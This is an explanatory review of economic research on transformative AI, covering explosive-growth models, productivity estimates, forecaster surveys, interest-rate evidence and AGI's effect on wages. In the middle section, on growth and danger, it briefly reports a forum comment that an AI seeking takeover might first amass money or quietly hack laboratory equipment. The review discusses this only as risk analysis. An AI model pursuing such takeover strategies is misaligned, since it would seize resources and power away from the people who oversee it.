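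Anton Korinek raised a different objection in *Comments on GWP Growth*, asking what was supposed to grow. Gross product counts what people consume and invest, but excludes the energy and maintenance that an AI system uses, because these are intermediate goods. Korinek imagines two trading islands, one of humans who sell oil and one of AIs whose economy nearly doubles every year. The humans enjoy some wonderful AI services, but these are a small part of what they buy, and their energy becomes more expensive. Their measured growth stays modest, or their living standards even fall. Korinek called an AI take-off with a stagnating human economy one of his central scenarios.

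If he is right, a growth threshold is a poor way to define transformative AI, because AI could change the world enormously without reaching it.

### From fast growth to danger

Karnofsky had prompted Davidson's investigation, and he used the results in the argument of *The Most Important Century*, a 2021 series of blog posts. In one post, he calculates that if the economy kept growing by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would need to produce several times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. The current period of steady growth must therefore be a brief exception, which could end in stagnation, collapse or explosive growth.

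Karnofsky argued that AI could cause explosive growth by automating everything people do to advance science and technology. He relied on Davidson's work for this claim and on Cotra's for the claim that such AI could arrive this century. He concluded that the long-run future might be decided within decades, possibly by AI systems with aims of their own.

Economics supports only the part of this argument that says explosive growth would raise the stakes. When output doubles every two or three years, whoever controls the economy soon controls vastly more resources. But the stakes rise equally for good and bad outcomes, and Davidson himself noted that explosive growth need not be good. The claim that catastrophe is likely needs a further premise, which for Karnofsky was chiefly misalignment. Someone who expects AI to do what its owners want could accept every growth model and worry about who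 owns the AI rather than misalignment.

The argument that growth leaves less time to react has a similar gap. Ten years of technical change in one year would strain courts, schools and regulators even if every AI system worked perfectly. It would make misalignment more dangerous only if developers need time to find the faults in one generation of AI before they build the next, and if AI speeds up that work less than it speeds up everything else.

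Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff is more directly relevant to AI risk than world output is. It estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. In the model, companies spend more on training while chips and algorithms improve. AI then takes over part of the work of improving them, so progress speeds up. A summary on the Astral Codex Ten wiki page *Open Philanthropy* gives the interval as about three years, with superintelligence within a year after that. The result depends heavily on how much more compute the last tasks need than the first 20%, which nobody had measured.

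Growth could also do harm without misaligned AI. In one of Roodman's simulations, the economy's take-off depletes natural resources so quickly that output crashes. Korinek's islanders suffer in a milder way, because AI demand raises the price of their energy. These are structural risks in the strict sense, but they also depend on people failing to protect the resource or share the gains, an assumption that does not come from growth models.

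The risk from misalignment does not depend on explosive growth either. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* pointed out that an AI trying to take over might first make a great deal of money, or might keep quiet and hack laboratory equipment, depending on which was the faster or more reliable way to get the technology it wanted. Jones's doubts about 30% growth are therefore a reason to expect slower economic change, but not a reason to think a takeover is correspondingly less likely.

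### Later models

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu built on Davidson's analysis in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), with funding from Open Philanthropy. They give three reasons to expect tenfold faster growth: AI workers would restore increasing returns, their numbers could grow very quickly, and automating many tasks in a short period would itself make output surge. They weigh these reasons against nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labor, but that high confidence is unwarranted.

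Their review describes alignment problems as an obstacle to growth, because companies will use fewer AI systems if they cannot get them to do what they want. Karnofsky argued that fast growth makes misalignment more dangerous. These claims can both be true, since misalignment that stays hidden would not slow deployment.

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the think tank FAI argued that both this review and Davidson's report are useful as thought experiments but limited as forecasting methods.

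The research organization Epoch AI turned the ideas into a simulation that anyone can run online. *GATE* (2025) is an integrated assessment model, a type best known from climate economics, but it links the economy to compute rather than to the atmosphere. Investment buys chips and better algorithms, which let AI automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Unlike the simplest growth models, *GATE* includes adjustment costs, which prevent investors from building unlimited capacity immediately. It also assumes that new ideas get harder to find.

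The model's results are scenarios that depend on parameters the user chooses. Two of the most important are how much compute it takes to automate the remaining tasks and how easily automated work can substitute for tasks that aren't automated. If full automation needs little more compute than companies can soon afford, growth can take off within years. If it needs far more, or if people still have to do essential tasks, the model gives a much slower transition.

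Davidson now works at the research group Forethought. In a September 2026 article listed on Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page, he argues that data shortages will slow an intelligence explosion, where AI rapidly improves itself, but will not prevent it.

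## How large and how soon do economists expect AI's effects to be?

Davidson and Karnofsky asked what would happen once AI could replace people altogether. Many economists who estimated AI's effects started instead from the AI they could already observe, and some expected annual gains several hundred times smaller than explosive growth. The two groups were partly answering different questions, but they also disagree about what very capable AI would do to an economy.

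### A gain of less than 1%

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu circulated in 2024. He calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1% a year.

The calculation relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a small improvement in one task raises the whole economy's productivity in proportion to that task's share of total costs. If bookkeeping makes up 1% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.1% fewer resources. AI's total effect is then the share of tasks it affects, weighted by their value, times the average saving on each.

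Acemoglu took the inputs from other people's research. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had rated which tasks language models could speed up substantially, and on their ratings about 19.9% of the economy's tasks were exposed. But a firm will not use AI for a task unless it pays. Maja Svanberg and colleagues had found that computer vision was worth its cost for only 23% of the work it could do, and applying that figure to all AI leaves 4.6% of the economy. Experiments with writers and customer-support staff suggested that AI saves 27% of labor costs. Since labor is a little over half the cost of these tasks, the total saving is about 14.4%, which gives

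$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

Acemoglu suspected that even this was too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. After allowing for harder tasks, he lowered the estimate to 0.53%. The argument's strength is that anyone who expects a much larger effect has to say which number is wrong or what the formula leaves out.

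By late 2026 the estimate is mainly of historical interest, because AI progress has undermined all three inputs. The exposure ratings describe GPT-4-generation models, which helped with pieces of a job, while AI agents can now complete long programming projects. The 23% reflects the expense of building a separate vision system for each use, but one language model can do many kinds of work with little adaptation. The savings figure is based on early chatbots. If AI instead affected half of all tasks, paid for itself in 80% of them and saved half the labor cost, the same formula would give a gain of about 11% over ten years, which is still only about 1% a year.

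Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at a larger estimate, 0.7 percentage points a year, without assuming better AI, according to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes a more basic objection, that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but dismisses its effect on research in a single sentence. If AI speeds up invention, productivity can keep rising after firms have made all the savings they can on existing tasks.

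### Large effects that arrive slowly

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford do include research, and they allow for far more capable AI than Acemoglu did. They still expect slow growth for decades because of the weak links that Jones described with Aghion in 2017.

Suppose AI could do some set of tasks infinitely well, and that those tasks now account for a share $s$ of GDP. With an elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ below one, output is multiplied by

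$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Software is about 2% of US GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only 2%. Jones and Tonetti also apply the formula to all work a person could do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity in that work would raise output by a little under 20%. The gain would be 50% at an elasticity of 0.5 and nearly 240% at 0.75, so the result depends heavily on a parameter that nobody has measured for AI.

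This is a one-time gain that assumes the rest of the economy stays fixed. In their full model, automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have since 1950, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer sector, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

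The paper's historical estimates are less certain than these precise figures make them look. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool how fast industries had automated, a step they call "heroic". Their lower estimate is that machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across private business, but this falls to 0.1 points if automation proceeded at half the measured rate. The problem with the fast scenario is that its simulated economy starts out growing at 4.2% a year, well above the actual US rate.

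In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that even the fast scenario is too slow, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the divide to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

AI could become dangerous soon even if it raises growth slowly. Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its risks forward. Almost every link must improve before an economy grows much faster, whereas an attacker needs to break only one. An AI that excels only at programming would add little to GDP but could help someone hack the financial system.

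### If AI can do everything

Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, thinks much of this literature avoids the interesting case. His paper *Taking AGI Literally* (2026) defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. By this definition, AGI leaves no weak links, because if any task still needed a person, the AI would not be AGI.

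Cunningham's draft essay counts human-equivalent AI as labor in the standard Cobb-Douglas model. He starts with 100 million human-equivalent AIs, roughly the number of top-end chips (in units of Nvidia's H100) likely to exist in 2030, and assumes their number doubles every year. If they were all in the United States, its effective workforce would also roughly double each year. Cunningham says output would then rise by a third annually, but with labor's exponent at two-thirds, the model implies that output would grow by a factor of $2^{2/3}$, an increase of about 59%. Investment would add capital to match, and output would soon double every year, until land, energy or minerals ran short.

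Slow adoption would do little to change this. Suppose firms take 20 years to close half the gap between what they produce and what they could produce, which means closing about 3.5% of it each year. If potential output doubles every year, after five years it is 32 times the starting level. Closing 3.5% of a gap that large is enough to double actual output in one year. Cunningham similarly argues that the more output a regulation prevents, the more people stand to gain by evading it.

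If customers prefer human teachers or therapists, people will keep some jobs and labor will keep some share of income, but the output of everything else will still double. Cunningham also doubts that the preference is strong, since most people now listen to recorded music and buy furniture from a catalog instead of paying a local musician or cabinetmaker.

The weakest step in Cunningham's argument is the count of AI workers. A chip can replace an office worker, but it needs a robot to lay bricks, and building robots takes factories, metal and time. Doubling the number of chips therefore does not double the effective supply of physical labor. This makes the first years of the boom less certain, though robots that can build robots would eventually remove the limit.

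Cunningham therefore disagrees with the weak-links papers less than he seems to. He argues that they find modest effects because they assume AGI is decades away, and he asks why their authors are so confident of that. Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth, but only once the last task is automated. In their model, infinite productivity in 95% of tasks (by value) raises output less than fourfold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3.

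### What forecasters expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to find out whether experts' disagreements are about AI itself or about its economic effects. The researchers came from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, and Open Philanthropy funded the work. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average.

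Respondents first gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030. On average, economists gave 39% to the slow scenario, in which AI is a good assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. They gave 47% to the moderate scenario, in which AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis drive anywhere people can. They gave 14% to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

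They then forecast the economy based on their own expectations, and again assuming each of the three scenarios in turn. The table gives each group's median forecasts for mid-century, based on their own expectations and under the rapid scenario. For comparison, US growth averaged 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025, and 62.6% of adults were in the labor force, meaning they had a job or were looking for one.

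| Group | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Adults in the labor force, 2050 | Labor force if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

No group's median is close to 30%. Economists forecast a fall in labor-force participation in the rapid scenario, and the researchers attribute about half of it, or around 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest to demographics and other trends. Economists gave wide ranges for this scenario. Their typical 80% interval was 1% to 7% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for labor-force participation. Their reasons for forecasting modest growth were slow adoption, trade wars, aging and the time it takes to build power plants and data centers. The Forecasting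 Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, adds that some economists saw a risk of extreme outcomes that would affect growth, such as war, social unrest or an existential catastrophe.

Cunningham doubts that such risks explain the modest forecasts. If economists thought rapid AI progress might either enrich or wreck the economy, their 10th-percentile forecast for growth up to 2030 should be lower in the rapid scenario than overall. It was higher, at 1.2% compared with 1.0%.

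Karger and colleagues concluded that economists disagree more about AI's economic effects than about how capable it will be, contrary to Cunningham's claim in an earlier essay that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Disagreement about how capable AI will be accounted for 0.3% of the total variation in economists' forecasts of 2030 growth, and disagreement about the economic effects of a given level of capability accounted for 16.1%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. For labor-force participation in 2050, the corresponding figures were 0.2% and 39.7%.

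Disagreement about capability looks unimportant, at 0.3%, partly because most respondents thought capability would have little effect on growth. If two economists differ by 20 percentage points on the chance of rapid progress, but both think it would add one percentage point to growth, their growth forecasts will differ by only 0.2 points. Someone who accepted Cunningham's argument would think the same 20-point difference mattered enormously. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different things under the same scenario, in which case some of the 16.1% is disagreement about capability.

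Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey. The institute's summary describes the 69 as "leading economists", but only two came from the group the researchers recruited for being well known. Respondents also saw historical data displayed prominently as they answered, which may have anchored their forecasts. Davidson had suspected the same problem in an earlier survey.

### Young workers

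In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) look for effects that have already happened, using records of millions of workers up to June 2026 from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They find no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. The first version of the study, in August 2025, put the gap at 13%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

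The 19% is a relative figure. If employment in the less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, employment in the exposed ones would be about 89. Some of the gap may therefore be jobs that were never created rather than jobs that people lost.

The main dispute is whether AI caused the decline in hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar declines in the United States and Britain. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard also found declines in Denmark, but these were not strongly linked to whether a young person's employer had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing these workers directly, the declines should be concentrated in firms that use it. J. Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that employment in highly exposed US sectors has lagged since late 2022 but wages there have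 not fallen, as they would if demand for labor had simply collapsed. There are other possible causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

The gap has kept widening with repeated updates, which makes a brief shock a less convincing explanation. These data cover the tools that firms use now, in the jobs where those tools work best. They can help show whether AI is replacing or complementing a particular group of workers, but they provide very little evidence about AGI, because AI could displace junior programmers and then stop improving, as earlier machines displaced typists without taking over every other job.

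Stable employment would not be very reassuring either. In the slow version of Jones and Tonetti's model, an economy heading for full automation looks the same for the next 75 years as one that will always need people for some tasks. Whether wages would fall after full automation is a separate theoretical question, and current payroll data offer no direct evidence on it.

### What interest rates imply

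Financial markets offer a test that looks further ahead. In a 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so either such AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. The academic version, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, derives the result from standard theory. In a simple textbook form, the real interest rate is

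$$r = \rho + \theta g + \delta$$

where $\rho$ is people's impatience, $g$ the expected growth of their consumption, $\theta$ how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and $\delta$ the yearly probability of extinction. People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. People who think they may be dead have little reason to save either. This makes the test unusual, because it should detect expectations of both good and catastrophic AI. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) applies the same reasoning to other long-term assets, including US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection with AI companies.

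Low interest rates are strong evidence that investors are not certain of explosive growth within decades, but investors may still see a small chance of it. Suppose $\rho$ is 1%, $\theta$ is 1 and ordinary growth is 2%, so that a 30-year loan pays 3% a year. If everyone were certain that growth would jump to 30% after 20 years, the loan would have to pay about 12%. With a 50% probability of the jump, it would pay about 5%. With a 10% probability, it would pay only 3.3%, and an increase that small would be hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in the bond market.

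Critics have also questioned the link between growth and saving. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", because it brings both more of the same goods and goods nobody could buy before. If AI will lead to treatments that add decades of healthy life, a dollar may be worth more to its owner once those treatments exist. That is a reason to save now, which would push interest rates down.

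Competition for wealth could instead make low interest rates stronger evidence against short timelines. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that once AI takes over people's work, the income goes to whoever controls the AI, and that richer households will control more of it. In the model, even moderate versions of this assumption raise interest rates substantially in the years before the AI arrives.

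The formula also depends on consumption rather than output. In Korinek's two-island example, the AI economy nearly doubles every year while human living standards stagnate. Investors who expected that outcome without extinction would have no reason to demand higher rates, even if they thought it would come soon.

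## Could AGI hold wages down to the cost of compute?

An employer will not pay a person more than the cost of a machine that can do exactly the same job. Hanson built this into his 2001 model, where wages fall along with computer prices. Researchers have since studied how far wages would fall and what could stop the decline.

In a 2017 paper on AI and income distribution, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz studied worker-replacing technical change, in which a new machine affects the economy just as an extra worker would. Suppose 100 workers share 100 units of buildings and equipment, and the wage is 5, as in the toy economy with an elasticity of 1. A firm then adds 300 robots that each do what a worker does. Output doubles, but four times as many workers, counting the robots, now share the same buildings and equipment, and the wage falls to 2.5. Each unit earns twice as much as before, so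 investors add more. Once there are 400 units, the wage is back at 5, but human workers' share of income has fallen from a half to an eighth.

If the 100 units are land, nobody can add to them, so the wage stays at 2.5. Much of the later disagreement about wages stems from this difference between inputs that people can produce and inputs they cannot.

### Automation against investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break work into tasks much smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, reading students' faces and grading problem sets. They rank these tasks by how much compute a machine would need to do them, and assume that machines can perform harder tasks every year. New occupations do not protect workers in this model, because a new job such as writing prompts for AI only recombines old tasks.

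Output depends on capital, labor and the automated share of tasks in the same way as in the weak-links model of Aghion and colleagues. One of Korinek and Suh's examples has ten units of capital for each worker and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.2. Their formula then gives these values:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
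| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Workers at first receive nearly all the gains from automation, because they can concentrate on the tasks that limit output. Once more than about 82% of tasks are automated, too many workers crowd into the remaining tasks and the wage falls. At 91%, some must return to tasks that machines also do, and from then on a worker earns exactly what a unit of capital earns. By that point the wage has fallen 85% from its peak, while output is higher than ever. In the earlier table of elasticities, extra machines never lowered the wage, but those machines could only do more of the same work. Here the amount of capital is constant and machines become able to do new tasks.

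More capital can postpone the fall. Labor stays scarce as long as capital per worker exceeds the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks. That takes more than 9 units of capital per worker when machines can do 90% of tasks, 99 units at 99% and 999 at 99.9%. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages can rise forever if a few tasks always remain unautomated and investment keeps capital above that ratio, but no amount of capital can keep labor scarce once machines can do every task.

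They simulate four versions of the race. In the first, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and wages grow about as they have for the past century. Two AGI scenarios use a 2023 forecast by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, with full automation after 20 years in one and five in the other. Growth in these is about ten times faster than in the first scenario, but wages collapse as the last tasks are automated. In the fourth, AI rapidly automates a large block of work and leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages also collapse, then recover when investment catches up.

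Which of these futures occurs depends on the number of very hard tasks, which nobody can determine from present data. Wages could rise rapidly until shortly before a collapse. Society can affect the outcome by reserving some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" can keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation also raises wages, but it forgoes a growing fraction of output.

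### Pay equal to the compute it saves

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, studies the economy after AGI has arrived. Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. His model begins with an equation for how much of each kind of work gets done:

$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

Here $\omega$ is a kind of work, such as nursing, $L$ is the human labor that goes into it, $Q$ is the compute, and $\alpha$ is how much compute it takes to replace one unit of human work. If $\alpha$ is infinite, only people can do the job. Restrepo defines AGI as the point at which $\alpha$ is finite, though possibly very large, for every kind of work. For physical jobs, $Q$ includes the energy and machinery a computer needs to do the work. For jobs that depend on a human touch, he assumes that enough compute can make up for its absence,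 and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better artificial doctor.

Restrepo also distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more valuable, for output to keep growing. His examples include producing energy, growing food and advancing science. Supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, can stay at its present level without holding back growth or becoming exorbitantly expensive.

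With AGI and ever more compute, machines eventually do at least some of the work in every bottleneck. If a bottleneck still depended on people alone, its work would become more valuable as the rest of the economy grew, until even a very expensive machine was worth using there.

From that point, a person's work is worth the compute it saves. Suppose it takes 10 units of compute to replace an hour of nursing and 2 units to replace an hour of bookkeeping. Someone who can do both should be a nurse, because that frees 10 units for other uses. Restrepo calls this figure the person's compute-equivalent units. When all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

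$$Y = A\,(Q + H)$$

where $Q$ is all the compute in the economy, $H$ is all human work in compute-equivalent units and $A$ is what one unit of compute produces. Before AGI, people and computers could multiply each other's productivity. Now their contributions simply add up.

Suppose $A$ is 1 and human work is worth 100 units of compute. With 100 units of actual compute, output is 200 and workers earn half of it. When compute grows to 900 and then to 9,900, output rises to 1,000 and then to 10,000. The wage bill stays at 100, so the labor share falls to 10% and then to 1%.

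People may continue to do all the supplementary jobs, but these jobs pay less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, since otherwise firms would automate them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, presents it as Restrepo's conclusion that most human work will survive, but Restrepo calls this an "intriguing possibility" and does not estimate how many jobs are supplementary. The limit on wages also makes this possibility less comforting than the headline suggests.

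### A falling share and a falling wage

Discussions of AGI often conflate three claims: that the labor share goes to zero, that wages stop growing, and that wages fall below today's level or even below what a person needs to live. One can be true without the others. In the example above, workers' share falls from 50% to 1% even though no one's wages fall.

The fall in labor's share of income is the most robust result, because it requires only that compute grow without limit while the number of people and the compute value of their work stay bounded. The claim that wages stop growing depends on technology not improving. In Restrepo's version of the model where AI does scientific research, a technology level $Z$ multiplies the whole of $A(Q+H)$, so wages rise with $Z$. If compute grows by 30% a year, and ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated, technology and wages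 grow by 10% a year and output by 40%, so labor's share still goes to zero.

Restrepo rejects the claim that wages must end up lower. In his proof, he imagines a "no-AGI zone" where people work by the old methods. Suppose 100 workers produced 80 units before AGI. Ten of them, with the same mix of skills as the rest, could move to the zone and produce 8 units. If these ten were earning only 7 in the AGI economy, the move would raise total output by 1. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so this gain can't exist. The ten must therefore be earning at least 8, and all 100 together at least 80.

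The proof concerns total wages, so a particular surgeon or programmer can still earn less. It also assumes that people and compute are the only scarce inputs. Suppose the ten workers, who make 8 units, need ten acres that rent for 0.2 units each. They pay 2 in rent and keep 6. If data centers bid the rent up to 0.7 per acre, the workers keep only 1. Restrepo acknowledges this and replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if it did not, the sum of wages and land rents could not fall, though this mainly helps people who own land.

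Restrepo's starting point is also a problem, because he compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute at all, whereas today's workers already benefit from a great deal of automation. In Korinek and Suh's example, the wage after full automation is 1, the same as with no automation but well below the 6.8 that workers earned at the peak. Neil Thompson, Danial Lashkari and Omeed Maghzian, in their comment on the chapter for the forthcoming volume, also doubt that moving from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*).

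### Gradual and sudden transitions

Restrepo describes two extreme paths from today's economy to that endpoint. On the compute-limited path, engineers know how to automate a job long before there is enough hardware to make it worthwhile. Firms automate the job only when a worker costs as much as the compute. Each occupation first loses the tasks that need the least compute, and pay may dip for a while as people move to the remaining tasks, but total wages rise throughout. If the economy follows this path, workers as a group end up better off than they are today, provided land and energy are not the limit.

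On the algorithm-limited path, hardware is plentiful, but no one yet knows how to automate some jobs. Once someone works out how to automate a job, firms switch to AI at once. Workers in jobs that AI cannot yet do may earn large premiums, because the rest of production is limited by how much they can do. When AI can do every task these workers can do, their pay drops abruptly to the cost of the compute that replaces them.

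Lichtenberg sees a resemblance in the American building trades, where construction workers who build data centers earn about 32% more than those on other projects. A building boom would raise electricians' pay even if AI automated nothing, so the pay gap is weak evidence that the economy has entered the algorithm-limited transition.

The cost of AI provides better evidence, but it is mixed. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a job would not remain too expensive to automate for long after AI first became able to do it. But Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run only 33 to 171 million copies of a frontier AI agent at once, compared with more than 3 billion workers worldwide. The same chips could run billions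 of copies of efficient open models. Compute may therefore remain scarce for the most demanding work after it has become plentiful for routine work.

### Below subsistence

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett argued that AGI could push wages below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to stay alive. He treats AGI as an enormous increase in the supply of labor. In the toy economy, adding 9,900 artificial workers to the 100 human ones, without adding buildings or land, cuts the wage from 5 to 0.5. If food and shelter cost 1, that wage is below subsistence.

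Better technology could make up the difference. A tenfold improvement in productivity would bring the wage back to 5, but every further quadrupling of the AI workforce would require productivity to double again. Barnett replies that technological progress must end at some point, while the pressure from artificial workers would remain. Critics of the essay asked why he counted AI as labor when it is a kind of capital, and capital has raised wages for two centuries. The label makes little difference, because the machine's ability to do the whole job without a person lowers the wage either way. The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that everything workers need apart from technology stays in short supply. If people and robots can build more of these things, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's example with buildings, the wage recovers.

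Low wages do not necessarily mean poverty. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, repeat in *Life after work* (2025) that wages may fall below subsistence, but predict that most people will still become much richer. That depends on people having income from investments or the state.

The best-known reply to forecasts of falling wages is comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse than you at everything. An investor who types faster than a secretary still hires one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on deals. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applies the principle to machines. Suppose an hour of compute can produce either $1,000 of medical care or $2,000 of electrical engineering, while a human doctor can produce $200 of care in an hour.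 Using the compute for medicine would mean giving up $1,000 of output, so the economy should use it for engineering and employ the doctor, even though the doctor produces only a fifth as much care.

The usual objection is that AIs, unlike the investor, can be copied by anyone with enough chips. Suppose firms can supply more of the same compute for $150 an hour. They will add AI engineers until another would be worth less than that, and then add AI doctors. An hour of the human doctor's work replaces a fifth of an hour of the AI's, so it is now worth $30. The doctor still has a comparative advantage in medicine and may still have a job, but that advantage doesn't guarantee a wage of $200 an hour.

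Smith answers that compute can never become too abundant for comparative advantage to matter, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for it. Restrepo's model supports part of this. If all AI work needed a tenth of the compute, each unit of compute would produce ten times as much, and the wage would be unchanged. But the model does not support Smith's further claim that the value of compute's best use rises without limit. With fixed technology, a unit of compute produces the same amount $A$ however much compute there is. When land or energy is scarce, each unit produces less and less, and the wage falls with it. This is also why trade between people and AI need not make each side specialize. When a very large economy trades with a small one, the large one can produce both goods and so set the price the small one gets.

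Smith's position is closer to Barnett's than the title *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* suggests. In a 2026 repost of the piece, he explains that good wages are possible but not guaranteed, and that they require a limit on AI that does not also apply to people. Compute may be such a limit, but energy is not, because people need it too. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after cars arrived, but they lost the competition for city land and for their owners' time. Smith therefore favors laws to keep data centers from using too much land and energy. He expects governments would step in before people starved, although he also mentions a famine in nineteenth-century India that cash crops are thought to have made worse.

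### If physical work stays human

AI could also automate office work long before robots can lay bricks. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist, model this case in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They divide the economy into intelligence work, which people can do remotely, and physical work, which includes surgery and classroom teaching. Kording illustrated the limits of intelligence to Penn Today with the example of restacking books on a table. A cleverer person might do it faster, but no faster than their hands can move the books.

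As AI takes over intelligence work, people move into physical jobs. Output rises, which increases the value of physical work, but more people compete to do it. In Kording and Marinescu's main version of the model, the wage moves with

$$\left(\frac{Y}{\beta}\right)^{1/0.6}$$

where $Y$ is output, $\beta$ is the share of workers in physical jobs and 0.6 is the elasticity of substitution between physical and intelligence work. Wage growth therefore reverses when the physical share starts to grow proportionally faster than output. If automation moved the share from 30%, roughly its current level in the United States, to 60%, output would have to double just to keep the wage where it was.

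In their baseline simulation, which holds the amount of each kind of capital constant, wages rise and then fall. This is more an illustration than a forecast, because they set two of the model's weights to produce that pattern. When they increase the weight of physical work in the economy from 0.2 to 0.35, wages rise all the way to full automation. Doubling the stock of physical capital makes wages rise faster and peak higher.

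More AI can also prevent the fall in wages. If the economy automates all intelligence work over five years while AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off. They also avoid a fall if AI capital doubles only every two years, unless AI services can easily replace physical ones, for example if people accept a virtual class instead of a teacher in the room. In that case, wages fall for a time. Such replacement raises output, so the conditions that are best for growth can lower wages.

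In the model, wages can fall only if the share of workers in physical jobs rises, which economists can measure. Kording and Marinescu cite a study of firms that use AI. It implies that this share has changed little or even fallen, so they infer that automation should still be raising wages. But if robots became as capable as the software, Restrepo's ceiling on pay would apply to physical jobs too.

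### Goods that only people can make

Thompson and colleagues raise several objections to Restrepo's assumptions. The most favorable to workers is that people value some things because a human made or did them. Adding compute can't replace an athlete, for example, because spectators pay to see a human struggle. In Restrepo's terms, $\alpha$ is infinite for this work and the economy never reaches AGI as he defines it.

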